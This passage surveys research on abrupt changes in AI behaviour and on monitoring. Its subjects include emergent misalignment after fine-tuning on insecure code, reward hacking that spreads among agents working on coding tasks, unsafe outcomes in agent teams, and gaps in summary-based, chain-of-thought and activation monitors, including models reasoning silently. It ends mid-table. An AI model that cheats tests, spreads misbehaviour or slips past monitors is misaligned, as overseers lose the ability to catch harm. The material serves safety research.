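| Per-token accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 7.7% |
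| 98% | 1 | 36.4% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 60.5% |

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They warned that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric had produced the apparent jumps in ability. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only if the answer exactly matches the correct one, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability.

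When Schaeffer and colleagues instead scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size. Small models had also looked incapable because the tests had too few questions. A model that answers 0.5% of questions correctly has about a 60% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test.

But sometimes only exact success matters. If a cyberattack works only when all 50 steps are right, the attacker's chance of success really does rise from 0.5% to 60%. Per-step accuracy can give advance warning of this jump if someone knows how many steps the attack needs.

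Later work found jumps that a change of metric does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that scores on two multiple-choice exams began to improve only once the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain level. The same happened with continuous metrics, such as the probability the model gave to the right answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure of error, so the average result may describe none of the models.

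### Jumps that an average conceals

A loss curve averages over everything a model is learning. If a model learns 10,000 equally important things, each abruptly but at a different time, learning one of them lowers the average loss by only a ten-thousandth of the total improvement. The curve therefore looks smooth and doesn't show when the model learned any particular thing.

Training seems to work roughly like this. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The loss on a token typically stayed level, dropped over a short period and leveled off again. They described this drop with an S-shaped curve:

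$$\ell_i(a)\approx \ell_i^{\text{post}}+\Delta_i\left[1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda_i(a-\tau_i)}}\right].$$

Here $a$ measures progress in training, $\tau_i$ is the time at which the model learns token $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the sharpness of the drop, $\Delta_i$ is its size, and $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ is the loss afterward. The drops had similar shapes, so the distribution of learning times was enough to reproduce the slope of the smooth average curve.

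Separating the loss by token doesn't always reveal what the model has learned, because one token can depend on several skills. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a small model to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by their loss curves, the groups corresponded to the positions of the digits. To find the skill of carrying a digit, they also had to separate the loss by the direction in which the model's parameters were moving.

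These results show that a smooth average can conceal abrupt learning, but they don't show a phase transition as physicists define it, which is a change that becomes sharper as the system grows. A sudden drop in one training run isn't enough to establish that. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) makes a stronger case by finding that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shift at the same time. The shift is therefore less likely to be an artifact of one metric, but the paper covers only small models.

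### Emergent misalignment

Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example causes misbehavior in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code that users had not asked for. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or expressed a wish to harm people. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, did not have this effect.

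The effect is real, but it varies across models and questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, then used another model to score its completions of 240 neutral sentence openings. Only two of the 12 became consistently more misaligned, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. In the original study, about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had selected afterward, but only 6% were on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

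In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, the alignment score stayed close to that of the secure-code version until step 8 of 40 and then fell sharply. By step 8 the model had learned 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code. Someone who tracked only its progress on that task would have seen little change after that, while its behavior outside the task got much worse.

This timing is approximate because Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as safe until the difference from the secure-code version was statistically significant. A more sensitive test might have found an earlier start. For another model, Qwen3-235B, the last safe step was 24 in one run and 12 in the other. Training on bad medical advice had a stronger effect than training on insecure code. It misaligned all 12 models tested, on average when they had learned only 39% of the task.

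### Looking for the moment of change

Two studies from 2025 looked more directly for abrupt change during fine-tuning. Edward Turner and colleagues used a simplified setup in which fine-tuning adjusts only a very small add-on to the model, called a rank-1 adapter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe the result as a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behavior. The proposed internal sign of this transition is a sudden turn in the path of the adapter's parameters. If $v_t$ lists these parameters at step $t$, the measure is

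$$c_t=\frac{(v_{t-5}-v_t)\cdot(v_{t+5}-v_t)}{\lVert v_{t-5}-v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+5}-v_t\rVert}.$$

It is $-1$ when the path is straight and $+1$ when it doubles back.

Lukas Arnold and Johannes Lörch divided the change in behavior into parts. Schreiber and Goldstein report that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in that study and deteriorated last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. An order parameter chosen to capture most of the change would therefore mainly track style and could miss the loss of alignment, just as principal component analysis can miss a rare transition.

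Rao and colleagues tested the internal sign on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model, using risky financial advice. They reproduced emergent misalignment and saw a sudden turn around step 200, but the turn did not match the rise in misaligned answers. In later rounds of training, the measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was getting better or worse.

Rao and colleagues also nearly drew a false conclusion about recovery because their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and further bad advice then had little effect. When they made the lengths similar, bad advice could misalign the model again. Their score had a threshold too. An answer counted as misaligned only if another model rated its alignment below 30 out of 100, so a gradual decline from 40 to 20 would look like a jump.

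Other evidence points to gradual change inside the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examined a model before any fine-tuning and identified a pattern in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The first training step was already linked to broad misalignment. Adding more of the pattern to the original model produced more misalignment, and blocking it throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

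It is unclear whether one such signal would work for every kind of bad data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) identified a direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from the same base model trained on bad medical advice made the medical model more misaligned. A monitor fitted to one case could therefore give wrong results in another.

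### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Behavior can also change when several copies of a model work together, even though the model stays the same. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In one task, they had to build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it couldn't do both.

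With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. When the task was to recommend news without spreading misinformation, the same model's gap was only 3 points, the smallest of the five models tested. Its behavior alone, or in a team on one of these tasks, would not have predicted its behavior in a team on the other.

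Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program or fix the harm they found. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to about 4 points. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, but naming a safety lead and writing a shared safety specification usually did. The study did not test teams of steadily increasing size, so it cannot show whether safety falls gradually or suddenly as a team grows.

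### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also copy one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labeled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of this gap may exist because some problems tempt agents more than others, so Vaid also planted cheats among the earlier submissions. With one planted cheat labeled accepted, the share of agents who cheated rose from 44% to 96% for the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% for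 GPT-4.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The cheat spread even when it was detected. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated anyway. A warning from an honest agent helped much more if it arrived before the system had accepted a cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents that could each see the work of six neighbors, and placed one persistent cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

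The planted cheater did not cause all of this. Its six neighbors made up only about 3% of the agents who were free to choose, so most of the first 11% must have started cheating for other reasons. Some agents, for example, cheated because they saw honest teammates fail the test. None of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the gap between 44% and 2% may partly reflect differences between problems.

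### When spreading passes a threshold

A simple model shows how a group can change while tests of isolated agents stay the same. Suppose each misbehaving agent exposes $k$ others, chosen at random, and each of them starts misbehaving with probability $q$. One case then leads to $kq$ new cases on average. If $kq$ is below 1, the average total from one initial case, including that case, is

$$1+kq+(kq)^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-kq}.$$

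If $kq$ is above 1, a single case can set off an outbreak that reaches a large share of the group. As an illustration, let $q$ be 15%, and suppose one agent in 10,000 misbehaves without seeing anyone else do so. For a population of a million agents, the model gives:

| Contacts, $k$ | $kq$ | Misbehavior in isolated tests | Misbehavior in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.01% | 0.025% |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
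| 8 | 1.2 | 0.01% | 31% |

The agents are identical in every row. Only the number of contacts differs, and a test of isolated agents does not measure it.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of this model in which agents can recover. The number of contacts, $k$, then includes only those an agent makes before it recovers or someone isolates it, so faster isolation can bring $kq$ below 1. In the paper's tests, agents rarely caused harm on normal tasks but often did after inheriting another agent's unsafe work. This suggests $q$ can be high even for agents that seem safe alone. Wu and colleagues emphasize that they did not demonstrate a chain of agents infecting one another.

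Vaid's 44% isn't an estimate of $q$ either, because it includes agents with several cheating neighbors. The model also assumes that contacts are random and that every exposure has the same effect, while real agents may work in closed groups and respond to labels and warnings. The threshold is a phase transition only in an infinite population. In a small team, the risk rises gradually as $kq$ passes 1.

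### Groups that follow the equation for a magnet

In one kind of experiment, the comparison with physics is more than an analogy. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly showed an agent the opinions of all the others and asked it to choose between two options, such as cats or dogs. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Let $m$ be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. In almost all cases, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

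$$P(m)=\tfrac12\bigl\{1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\bigr\},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of conformity and $h$ is the model's own preference. In a large group, opinion settles where

$$m=\tanh[\beta(m+h)].$$

This is the mean-field equation for a magnet in an external field. It is a good approximation here because every agent responds equally to all the others.

If $\beta=2$ and $h=0.2$, agents in an evenly divided group choose the first option 69% of the time, and a large group ends up about 99% in favor of it. But if nearly everyone starts with the second option, about 94% continue to support that option. This majority for the second option can no longer last once $h$ exceeds about 0.27, when agents in an evenly divided group choose the first option about 74% of the time. A small change in individual preference can therefore determine whether a group gets stuck with an opinion that most of its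 members would otherwise reject.

De Marzo and colleagues tested this boundary by starting groups in the state that went against their preference. The boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed in that state from those that left it. The researchers also added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50. On one question, the group changed its opinion and did not change back after the researchers removed the added agents, so a later inspection would have found no manipulators.

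*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) studied agents playing a simple coordination game and found that outcomes matched a mean-field prediction only above a critical group size. A test with a few agents may therefore poorly predict how a large deployment will behave.

De Marzo and colleagues studied agents that had no memory, no task to complete and no chance to argue. They call a group misaligned if it settles on the opposite of what it would choose when starting from an even split, and that choice need not be harmful. To cheat on a programming task, an agent must also find a method that works, so the same equation may not describe how cheating spreads.

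## Monitoring AI through written summaries and visible reasoning

Companies that run AI services can't have people review everything their models do, so they need a shorter account of it. They can have another model summarize the activity, or they can monitor the reasoning that many models write out before they act. The summaries and the written reasoning are both effective descriptions in words. How far people can trust them depends on how often they omit harmful behavior, which their average quality doesn't show.

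### Hierarchical summarization

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a system that the AI company Anthropic used when it first let its Claude models operate computers. The system works in four steps, each of which can lose information.

First, a model summarizes each interaction, meaning one prompt and Claude's response. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, while the summary has only a few hundred. The summary covers what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and facts such as the languages used. Much of the omitted material is probably useless, but the model has to choose what to keep based on this one interaction alone, and the next step uses only the summaries.

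Next, a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report lists the kinds of use and possible harms, and cites representative interactions. It may omit a single unusual interaction among 300. A report on one user also can't show patterns across users, so Anthropic has a separate system, Clio, for finding those.

The model then assigns a harm class, using guidance that defines several tiers with examples of each. The class determines which cases go to human reviewers. Reducing a report to one label discards nearly everything in it, and a case labeled too low may never reach a reviewer.

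Finally, reviewers read the reports on the selected users. If a report seems to show a violation, they check the original interactions it cites and a random sample of the user's prompts. This restores the missing detail and protects users from false accusations. It is less useful for finding harm that the report left out, because reviewers open the originals only after the report makes them suspicious. Even then, if one of a user's 300 interactions is harmful and the report doesn't cite it, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has a 1 in 15 chance of seeing it.

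### What the validation measured

Anthropic staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. The sample included real use and red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to misuse the system. Raters graded each summary's accuracy and completeness as "Yes," "Mostly," "Partially" or "No." Counting grades of "Mostly" or better, 96% of the summaries were accurate enough for judging harm, and 98% were complete enough.

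These are good results, but Sumers and colleagues don't give a separate rate for harmful interactions. By the inequality in the first section, the share of harmful interactions with incomplete summaries is at most 2% divided by the share of the sample that was harmful:

| Harmful share of the sample | Highest possible rate of incomplete summaries among harmful interactions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
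| 20% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 2% or less | 100% |

The red-teaming probably made harmful cases more common in the sample than in ordinary use, so the 98% figure is more informative than it would be for random traffic. How much more informative depends on the share of harmful cases in the sample.

Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the reports on overall usage are harder to check because they contain more abstract inferences, but found them highly reliable in practice. They compared the harm classes with the reviewers' judgments to measure precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful cases that get flagged).

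Recall is hard to measure this way if reviewers open the originals only when a report looks suspicious. Suppose there are 100 harmful users, the reports reveal the harm for 70 of them, and the system flags 63 of those 70. Reviewers would know of only 70 harmful users, so recall would appear to be 90% when it was 63%.

Apart from activity by known red-teamers, the most harmful behavior the monitoring found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Serious misuse may well have been rare, but a monitor that missed serious misuse would have produced the same finding.

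### Testing on harmful cases

A more direct test would use only cases known to be harmful. If the monitor misses a fraction $m$ of them, the chance that it catches all of $n$ independent cases is $(1-m)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $m$ is below 5%, a tester needs

$$0.95^{\,n}\le 0.05,$$

which gives $n=59$. About 60 harmful cases without a miss are therefore enough. With one miss, the tester needs 93 cases, and showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 without a miss.

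The test cases also have to resemble the harm that worries people. Testing on sixty versions of the same spam campaign gives little evidence about whether attempts to buy explosives would be caught. The test should also follow each case through every step until it reaches a reviewer. If three successive steps each preserve the evidence in 95% of the harmful cases that reach them, the reviewer sees the evidence in only about 86% of cases. A tester could place known harmful interactions among a user's ordinary ones and vary the number of ordinary ones to see when the harm no longer appears in the report.

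No published test like this exists, but that doesn't prove that the summaries fail. Anthropic's system instructs the summarizing model to look for harm, so the summaries may preserve harmful details better than ordinary ones. If so, the rate of incomplete summaries among harmful cases could be below 2%.

### Harm that only a summary reveals

Summaries can also reveal harm that a detailed check of each interaction would miss. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that judges one interaction at a time has little evidence to distinguish the two.

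Suppose clicks on advertisements make up 20% of a tester's requests and 40% of a click farm's. A single ad click only doubles the odds that the user runs a click farm. But over 300 independent requests, a tester would make about 60 ad clicks and a click farm about 120. A cut-off at 90 ad clicks would misclassify fewer than one in 1,000 users of either kind.

A classifier that reduces each interaction to a harm score discards a harmful pattern spread across many clicks, because each click looks harmless. A summary that records what the user did preserves the pattern. The full record contains it too, but is too long for anyone to read in full. Scoring and summarizing are both forms of coarse-graining, and the better choice depends on the harm.

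Each interaction in a click farm consists mainly of clicking, so the first summary is likely to include it. A summary is more likely to omit a detail that looks trivial alone and matters only in combination with another. *SEAM* (2026) studies harm of this kind in AI agents that operate computers. The harm is apparent only from several screens together, not from the user's instruction or any single screen. For example, one screen might show that a customer has asked not to be contacted, while another shows a mailing list that includes the customer.

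The benchmark has 3,000 cases. Across 11 models, agents often carried out harmful tasks that they refused when the harm was stated openly. *SEAM* tests agents, not monitors, but a monitor that summarized each screen separately could miss the connection between them in the same cases. The agents recognized the harm but failed to act on that recognition, which is mildly encouraging for monitors because they only have to recognize the harm and report it.

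Summarization can also reveal harms nobody listed in advance. Anthropic instructs the summarizer to flag overtly harmful use even if its specification of harms doesn't describe it. The system flagged attempts to buy components and precursors for explosives, which the specification did not explicitly cover. Many of the methods in earlier sections need somebody to define the dangerous state first. Summarization can sometimes work without that definition, although this example doesn't show how often. Buying explosive precursors is also easy to recognize as dangerous, and a less familiar harm might not be.

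### An outside test on malicious tasks

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, tested monitors on cases known to be malicious. Their benchmark, CUAHarm, includes 52 computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or deleting system logs, which agents carried out in an isolated environment. It also includes 52 simpler harmful requests, for example to write fake news. Four language models served as monitors for nine agents. Averaging over all the combinations gives these detection rates:

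| Type of request | What the monitor read | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Simple harmful requests | Actions, reasoning and instruction | 94% |
| Computer tasks | Actions, reasoning and instruction | 77% |
| Computer tasks | Actions only | 65% |

The monitors therefore missed about 23% of the malicious computer tasks even when they could read the agent's reasoning. The drop to 65% doesn't measure the value of the reasoning alone, because those monitors also lacked the user's instruction. The last row also excludes tasks that the agent refused immediately, which may have been easy to recognize as malicious.

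Tian and colleagues then tried hierarchical summarization with two monitors on one agent. The reported gain is no more than 4% in one version of the paper's abstract and up to 13% in the latest version. The newer of the two monitors had caught 40 of the 52 tasks by reading the reasoning. If these gains are percentage points, they correspond to about two and seven more tasks, and a gain of two could easily be chance.

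The detection rate counts only malicious tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. False alarms on harmless tasks could be a serious problem, because the standard monitor judged a task malicious if it flagged any step, and an agent could take up to 15 steps. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless steps, independently of one another, it would flag 14% of harmless 15-step tasks.

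CUAHarm provides the kind of conditional error rate that Anthropic's validation lacks, but its results can't substitute for measuring that rate in Anthropic's system. CUAHarm tests separate tasks, while summarization should help most with patterns across many interactions. Its monitors were also models from 2024 and 2025. Current models might do better, although GPT-4o, the oldest monitor tested, had the highest average.

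### Visible reasoning as a partial account

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In one of Tian and colleagues' examples, an agent created a folder and copied pictures into it. A monitor that read only the commands classified this as harmless, but flagged it when it also read the reasoning, which described the transfer as stealthy. Adding the reasoning doesn't always help. In another case, the monitor correctly flagged an attempt to overheat a computer when it read only the commands, but misclassified it as a routine test when it also read the reasoning.

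Visible reasoning describes only part of the model's computation. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, one token carries at most about 17 bits of information. To produce that token, a large network computes at least hundreds of thousands of activations. Most of this detail is probably irrelevant to safety, but a reader can't tell from the text alone whether something important is missing.

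Visible reasoning differs from a summary written afterward because it is part of the computation. The model uses what it has already written to produce the next token. If a problem takes more steps than the model can carry out while producing one token, the model has to write down intermediate results, which a monitor can read. Visible reasoning should therefore be most informative about tasks that the model can't do without it.

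That makes it important to know how much models can do without writing anything down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined this ability and how well models can control what their reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

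They also call both measures imperfect proxies. A model's ability to solve a problem silently shows when a monitor can no longer count on the text, but not how often the text will be incomplete, because the model may still write out every step. If a harmful plan takes four steps of reasoning, a model that can manage only three silently has to write something down. Once it can manage four, it no longer has to. A gradual improvement in silent reasoning could therefore quite suddenly remove the guarantee that some of the plan's reasoning appears in the text.

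Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

Outsiders often get even less than the written reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that in May 2026, OpenAI gave users summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text. Anthropic's options included a model-written summary, and some of its models omitted the reasoning by default. A customer or regulator who monitors such a system may therefore have only a summary of reasoning that is itself a partial account, and can't check the summary against the original as Anthropic's own reviewers can.

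*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) accepts that some misbehavior will go unnoticed and recommends monitoring reasoning alongside other safety methods. It also urges developers to consider how their decisions affect the ability to monitor reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training method that improves this ability by rewarding reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. The method doesn't use a monitor, so it avoids training a model against the monitor that is supposed to catch it.

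The measure they use is mutual information. For a given prompt, the mutual information between the reasoning $T$ and the output $Y$ is

$$I(T;Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{\Pr(Y\mid T)}{\Pr(Y)}\right],$$

which is how much, on average, the reasoning helps to predict the output. Reasoning that reveals which of two equally likely answers the model will give is worth 1 bit. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, reasoning that reveals only whether the output is harmful is worth about 0.0015 bits. Like the averages used to fit other effective descriptions, this one gives very little weight to rare harm.

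In tests by Bakker, Anwar and their coauthors, the method still improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training. In models without this problem, it made unsafe responses easier to predict, both for monitors that read the reasoning and for probes, which read the model's activations.

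## Simplified models of a neural network's internals

A monitor can also read a model's activations. A large model computes too many activations for anyone to follow, so researchers simplify them. They keep only a few directions in the space of activations, rebuild the activations from a list of learned features, or train a small classifier to detect one property. They fit each of these simplified models to a sample of activations, and it can fail on inputs unlike those that produced the sample.

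### Projections, sparse autoencoders and probes

Let $h$ be the list of activations at one layer of the network for one token, usually thousands of numbers. A projection keeps the part of $h$ that lies along a few perpendicular directions, the columns of $V$:

$$\hat h=VV^{\top}h .$$

Researchers usually choose these directions with principal component analysis or the closely related singular value decomposition, so the choice depends on what varied most in the sample.

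A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes $h$ by learned features:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wh+b),\qquad \hat h=Dz .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the "dictionary" $D$ is the direction of one feature, and $z_i$ is that feature's strength. Training minimizes $\lVert h-Dz\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$, averaged over the sample. The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding $h$, and the second keeps most features at zero. One public autoencoder for the model Llama 3.1 8B turns 4,096 activations into 65,536 possible features. Researchers try to name a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

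A linear probe reduces the activations $h$ to a single score, $w\cdot h+b$, with weights $w$ fitted to labeled examples. Running it takes very little compute because the model has already produced $h$.

Researchers can put the output of a projection or autoencoder back into the network and check whether the network's predictions change. A probe doesn't have to reproduce the network's behavior, so it can discard nearly everything except the property it detects.

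### The bracket experiment

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simplified network still behaves like the original on new kinds of input. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of nested brackets such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. It does this with attention, which compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one.

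Friedman and colleagues projected the keys and queries in the second layer onto a few directions computed from 1,000 training sequences. With only four dimensions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time when the arrangement of brackets had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always correct, but the simplified network often made different predictions. The familiar test sequences were also shorter, so they tested short and long unfamiliar sequences separately and found a gap between the two networks in both.

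The directions with the most variation seem to record coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which are often enough for familiar sequences. Unfamiliar sequences require finer distinctions, but the projection drops these because they vary less. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified network did poorly at depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training range, while the original network succeeded.

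Another simplification made the network look more accurate than it was. Attention normally spreads over several positions, and Friedman and colleagues replaced it with a version that uses only the highest-scoring one. The simplified version closely matched the original except on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but gave the others enough to spoil the prediction. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have missed these errors, because it left out the extra attention that caused them.

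Friedman and colleagues then trained somewhat larger networks on Java code. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on other programming languages than on Java. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference to agreement, perhaps because code written by people offers other clues to the right bracket. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one part of the network reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in unfamiliar languages.

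These networks were tiny compared with current language models. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might narrow the gap, but the simplification could still omit a feature that varies little.

### A theorem about distribution shift

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) proves that a small shift in the inputs can expose a simplification's errors. The paper is about predictions from tables of data, such as which customers will leave a company, but the theorem also applies to simplified networks.

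Suppose the original and the simplified model have nearly the same average loss on the ordinary distribution $P$, with a difference of at most $\varepsilon_0$. Suppose also that in some region $A$ the simplified model's average loss is higher by at least $\delta$. Now mix in a share $\lambda$ of extra cases from $A$:

$$\tilde P=(1-\lambda)P+\lambda P(\cdot\mid A).$$

On this new distribution, the simplified model's loss exceeds the original's by at least

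$$\lambda\delta-\varepsilon_0 .$$

The extra cases add at least $\lambda\delta$ to the difference, and the others can reduce it by at most $\varepsilon_0$.

For example, suppose the loss is 1 whenever the simplified network disagrees with the original, and the two disagree in 0.1% of ordinary cases but in half the cases in $A$. If a tenth of the new cases are extra ones from $A$, the networks disagree at least 4.9% of the time, about fifty times as often as before.

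The theorem assumes that a region like $A$ exists. Such a region exists for any simplification that makes mistakes, so the theorem can't be used to tell good simplifications from bad ones. It also doesn't help anyone find the region or predict whether inputs will shift toward it. Li recommends using several about equally accurate explanations instead of one. This should help if they fail in different places, but not if they all leave out the same thing.

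### Autoencoders on unfamiliar inputs

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, explain geometrically why an autoencoder can become less faithful, meaning that it reflects the model's actual computations less well. An autoencoder learns directions in which activations were large during its training. Different inputs, such as financial filings instead of general web text, can make the model use other directions. The researchers measure the mismatch by

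$$\Delta=\lVert \Pi_{\text{new}}-\Pi_{\text{dict}}\rVert_F ,$$

where $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the most active directions for the new inputs and $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ onto the main directions of the dictionary. They prove that the extra activation lost by projecting onto the dictionary's directions lies between two multiples of $\Delta^2$.

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, with a mean square of 9 along the first and 1 along the second. A dictionary that keeps only the first dimension loses 10% of the total mean square. If new inputs produce the same pattern rotated by 30 degrees, the same dictionary loses 30%.

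Lim and colleagues repair the dictionary by rotating it toward the new directions and then refitting the features. The repair needs about 2,048 unlabeled activations from the new setting. They tested it on autoencoders and on transcoders, which rebuild the output of part of a network from its input. For a transcoder on the small model GPT-2, they used prompts that tend to induce false statements. Replacing the real activations with rebuilt ones changed the model's prediction loss by 0.047 before the repair and 0.001 after it. For an autoencoder on the much larger Llama 3.1 8B, the change fell only from 0.065 to 0.060.

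Rotation alone reduced the mismatch for the GPT-2 transcoder to zero but made its explanations less faithful. The researchers measured faithfulness by removing the top 32 features and recording how much the model's score for its prediction fell, since removing features that matter should lower it a lot. The drop was 0.74 before rotation, 0.44 after rotation alone, and 0.96 after both steps. The theorem therefore covers only part of what makes an explanation faithful.

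The repair also depends on an average over the new inputs. A sample of 2,048 independent activations has a 19% chance of including a state that occurs once in 10,000 activations. The repair can help when most inputs change in a way developers can sample, but it is unlikely to help with a rare state that the sample misses.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends testing separately whether an autoencoder rebuilds activations, recovers known features and preserves the model's behavior. It also reports that specialized sampling and changes to the training objective can improve access to rare concepts.

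Features may partly capture a concept that was missing from their training data. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) left out one category, the tench (a kind of fish). Combinations of features learned from other categories still identified it with an F1 score of 0.80, where 1 is perfect. But the training does not ensure that features will respond correctly to unfamiliar inputs.

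If researchers find no mechanism for deception in a simplified model of a network, they can't conclude that the network itself is safe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the finding applies only to the simplified model, since the original network may use a different mechanism.

Researchers often have no known answer against which to check what interpretability tools find in the strongest models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's safety reports for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 used these tools to look for signs that a model knew it was being tested but had not written this down. Nobody knows whether the model did, so it is hard to know how much to trust the tools. The paper proposes testing them on unusual behavior whose cause researchers can check by changing the prompt. A tool that does well on these tests deserves more trust, but only if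 the test cases are similar enough to the real questions.

### Probes for Gemini

Probes are easier to check because developers can test them on labeled cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the probes were trained without very long prompts, because these can run to a million tokens and handling their activations takes a lot of computing resources.

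| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
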